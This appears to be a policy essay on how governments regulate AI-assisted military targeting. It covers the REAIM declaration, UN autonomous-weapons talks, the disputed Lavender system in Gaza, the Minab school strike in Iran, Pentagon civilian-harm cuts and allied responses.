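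The host country's list of endorsers in REAIM's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) includes 24 of NATO's 32 members. The eight missing are the United States, Poland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Slovakia, Montenegro and North Macedonia. Four of these border Russia or its ally Belarus, but fear of Russia does not seem enough to explain their reluctance to accept limits, since Finland and Norway also border Russia, Ukraine is fighting it, and all three endorsed the document. Poland and the Baltic states may have wanted to avoid displeasing the United States, though Romania, which also relies on American protection, endorsed it too. Unless these governments publicly explain their absence, it is weak evidence of what they think about human control.

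Australia offers better evidence that such documents affect national policy. Its defence department states that its March 2026 rules implement the commitments it made in the Political Declaration and at the first two REAIM summits. Australia thus kept principles that Washington helped to write and then stopped promoting. It then also endorsed the 2026 document. However, The Cove's essay points out that Australia did not join the 42 states that called for "meaningful human control" at UN talks in September 2025, and that it had co-sponsored working papers there with Britain and the United States.

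Endorsing the document does not predict restraint in buying software. NATO's operational command, which serves both endorsers and non-endorsers, uses Maven. France endorsed the document and is building Arcadia with a "kill web", while Poland did not endorse it and bought Maven. Signing a pledge of responsible use is compatible with buying the software it covers, so the pledge's effect, if any, would show only in how the government then configures the software and what orders it gives.

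### The United Nations and the limits of "autonomous"

Governments agreed in Geneva on 21 November 2026 to begin drafting international rules on autonomous weapons after 13 years of talks. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to produce a text. Governments did not decide whether the text will be binding. The United States wanted a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules.

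Most AI targeting software probably falls outside these talks because a person formally approves each strike. The negotiators could still affect it, depending on how they define the human role. A manufacturer could meet a rule that requires only human approval by adding a button, which an officer could press every few seconds. If the rule instead required enough time and information to judge each target, governments would find that standard hard to ignore in their decision-support systems too.

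A separate track at the UN General Assembly covers military AI in general. The Netherlands and South Korea sponsored its resolutions in 2024 and 2025, and the second called for three days of informal talks in Geneva in June 2026. The United States supported the 2024 resolution but voted against the 2025 one, arguing that it risked creating a "global governance regime" over a critical technology. Before the November decision, Just Security predicted that if governments moved their talks on autonomous weapons to the Assembly, they would be unlikely to accept a second formal process there on military AI as a whole. Decision support could then have no forum of its own, even though armed forces already use it every day.

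### The disputed record of Lavender

Israel has not endorsed the 2026 REAIM document and is not a NATO member, but its war in Gaza is the best-known case of AI-supported targeting. The main account of Lavender, the system that scores people as possible militants, is journalist Yuval Abraham's April 2024 report in +972 Magazine and Local Call, which relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They described a list of up to 37,000 people, an error rate of about 10 per cent and approvals that took about 20 seconds. They also said that in the war's first weeks officers could accept 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant.

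The Israeli military acknowledged that Lavender exists but rejected this description. According to The Cove's summary of its reply, the military called the system a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, designed "to aid human analysis, not to replace it". It called the reported figures "baseless in fact".

The figures matter because they imply very different amounts of human work:

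| Assumption | Time to review 37,000 names | People wrongly listed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds each, 10% error | About 206 hours | 3,700 |
| 200 seconds each, 1% error | About 2,056 hours | 370 |

In the first row, one officer could review the whole list in 26 eight-hour shifts. The process in the second row is ten times slower and ten times more accurate, but an officer would still have little more than three minutes to decide whether a person was a fighter.

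The two accounts are partly compatible. A database that cross-references sources can also produce a ranked list, and officers in a hurry can use a tool meant to aid analysis as a substitute for it. The remaining dispute is over what officers did, and the military has the approval logs that could settle it. Neither the testimony of six anonymous witnesses nor a denial without records can establish an average review time for a whole army.

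The defence analyst Peter Layton, cited in The Cove's essay, thinks the problem starts before anyone approves a target. In his view, AI is biased towards easy targets and things it can count, and it encourages its users to act. An army could set a three-minute minimum and still end up with a target list full of people whose phones were easy to track.

### Iran and the school in Minab

The United States used Maven in the war on Iran that it and Israel began on 28 February 2026. *Beyond Targeting*, a study from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, cites media reports that the software was key to the high pace of attacks. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) puts that pace at more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Tollast and colleagues report nearly 900 strikes in the first twelve hours, but the two figures are not directly comparable because several strikes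 can hit one target.

Even a very accurate process makes mistakes at 1,000 targets a day. If staff were right about 998 of them, they would still attack two wrong ones.

One strike hit a school in the southern Iranian town of Minab and killed about 120 children, according to Newsweek. That figure excludes any adults who died. Press reports citing American officials give three explanations: outdated intelligence, warnings that staff ignored, and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, The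 Next Web reported.

The three explanations can all be true at once, but an ally would learn something different from each.

| Explanation | What the strike's records would show | What an ally could require |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated intelligence | An old image or file, with no later check | An image of a set maximum age |
| Ignored warnings | An objection that nobody answered | A written answer before approval |
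| Too much reliance on AI | Quick approval, with the other evidence unopened | One source from outside the software |

If the fault was an old file, an army without AI could have made the same mistake, as NATO did in 1999 when it bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which its maps had misidentified. Software might have caught the error by comparing the file with a recent image. But software can also contribute to such an error, because it may give an outdated entry the same symbol and kind of score as a current one. In that case, the label "human error" would be accurate but would leave out part of the cause.

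Debate in Washington has focused on speed. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) covers a hearing on 16 September at which critics made that argument. Gary Corn, a former legal adviser to the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, told CNN that the question was how fast a military chooses to "run with scissors", and that the present approach was to sprint. Supporters of speed can answer that Iran's missile launchers move and that a slow campaign would have given them time to fire. That is a good argument for launchers, but a school does not move, so the staff had no comparable reason to hurry over that building.

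### Cuts to American civilian protection

In August 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan to reduce civilian harm, with 133 actions under 11 objectives. The DoD Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, found in May 2026 that the department had mostly met seven objectives and partly met the other four by February 2025. The department had hired specialists, set up a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence and begun building a shared database on civilian harm, which was due to go into use in October 2025.

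In February 2025 two senior officials proposed major changes to the plan. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, had not announced a decision by April 2026, but parts of the department acted as if he had. They ended funding for the database, stopped holding steering committee meetings and lost or reassigned many of the specialists. An official at one combatant command, which runs American operations in a region, said it had largely given up its civilian-harm staff and duties by March 2025. At the end of September 2025, the plan's deadline, none of its 11 objectives was fully complete.

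The plan would probably have run late even without the cuts, because fifteen parts of the department had trouble hiring qualified people and the steering committee took until December 2024 to decide which offices were responsible for which actions. The inspector general warned that the department might now fail to comply with its own civilian-harm policy, which a federal law requires it to have. The under secretary for policy agreed only in part and saw no need for a plan to ensure compliance.

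These losses came about a year before the attack on Iran, so the department cannot defend them by arguing that the war forced it to move people elsewhere. Nobody has shown that the missing staff would have prevented the Minab strike, and the inspector general's evaluation does not cover that question.

Early in President Trump's second term, CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes* reported that American commanders had gained more freedom to choose targets, which widened the range of people they could attack. Hegseth shared the story and wrote "Correct". It was unclear whether the change reached every command.

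The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Quarterly Newsletter* (2026), however, describes a new edition of the service's targeting doctrine that adds requirements for reducing and responding to civilian harm. The edition also incorporates updates from joint doctrine, including 50 revised definitions. The department has fewer people to help airmen follow the stricter doctrine, though, and for strikes planned this year the reduction in staff probably matters more.

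### How allies responded

Allied governments responded to the war in Gaza mainly by restricting arms exports. Britain suspended about 30 of some 350 export licences for Israel in September 2024. In August 2025, Germany stopped approving exports of weapons that Israel could use in Gaza, then resumed in November. Britain based its decision on the treatment of detainees and the supply of aid. Ministers said they could not reach a firm conclusion about how Israel chose its targets, partly because they lacked information on the intended targets and the civilian harm Israel expected. Parliaments and courts are unlikely to be able to judge another state's targeting from outside if a close partner with its own intelligence agencies could not.

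The wars did not slow purchases of targeting software. NATO declared Maven fully operational less than four months after the attack on Minab, and Poland signed its contract nine months after the attack. The European governments that turned away from Palantir did so mainly because of concerns about sovereignty.

Bases give allies a stronger hold over American operations, because an aircraft that cannot land or refuel cannot fly the mission. Gallego warned in his letter that a serious accident with an autonomous weapon could lead a host country to restrict or withdraw American access, and that an adversary might try to cause such an accident for that reason. A host can also set conditions on flights, as Italy does at Sigonella, where Rome approves each armed drone flight. A host that wanted such conditions to cover how targets are chosen and passed to pilots would need to extend them to data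 and software, because rules about take-offs do not govern target selection. Germany's experience over Ramstein suggests that courts will not impose such conditions on a reluctant government.

No allied government appears to have announced a change to its own rules on evidence, review time or acceptable civilian deaths because of Gaza or Iran. The British ministry came closest when it admitted weaknesses in its civilian-harm policies, but it has not yet fixed them. Australia's policy of March 2026 mentions neither war. It appeared in the weeks after the Minab strike but carries a 2025 copyright date, so its drafters had probably finished before the strike. Britain and others reportedly limited the intelligence they shared for the boat strikes, which shows that allies can act quickly when they think an American campaign is unlawful. Those limits affected who receives information and did not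 change any ally's own targeting procedure.

Several things could explain the lack of visible change:

- **Secrecy.** Rules of engagement and casualty limits are usually classified, so an ally could have tightened them without telling anyone.
- **Distance.** Governments may regard Lavender as an Israeli problem and Minab as an American one, and believe that their own officers would have done better.
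- **Missing findings.** Until the Pentagon publishes its account of Minab, an ally does not know whether to change its image rules, its handling of objections or its training.
- **Russia.** European governments fear a war in which they would need to strike hundreds of targets a day, and may be unwilling to slow anything down.

NATO's targeting doctrine dates from 2021, so its five-yearly review is due about now. An ally that wanted to learn from Minab could propose a limit on the age of the images used to plan a strike, or a rule that someone must answer every objection before a strike goes ahead. The United States could propose its new language on AI that starts steps in the targeting cycle. Even if the allies rejected that language, American forces could still apply it in NATO operations, because the United States reserved the right in 2021 to follow its own doctrine. The public cannot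 now read that doctrine.
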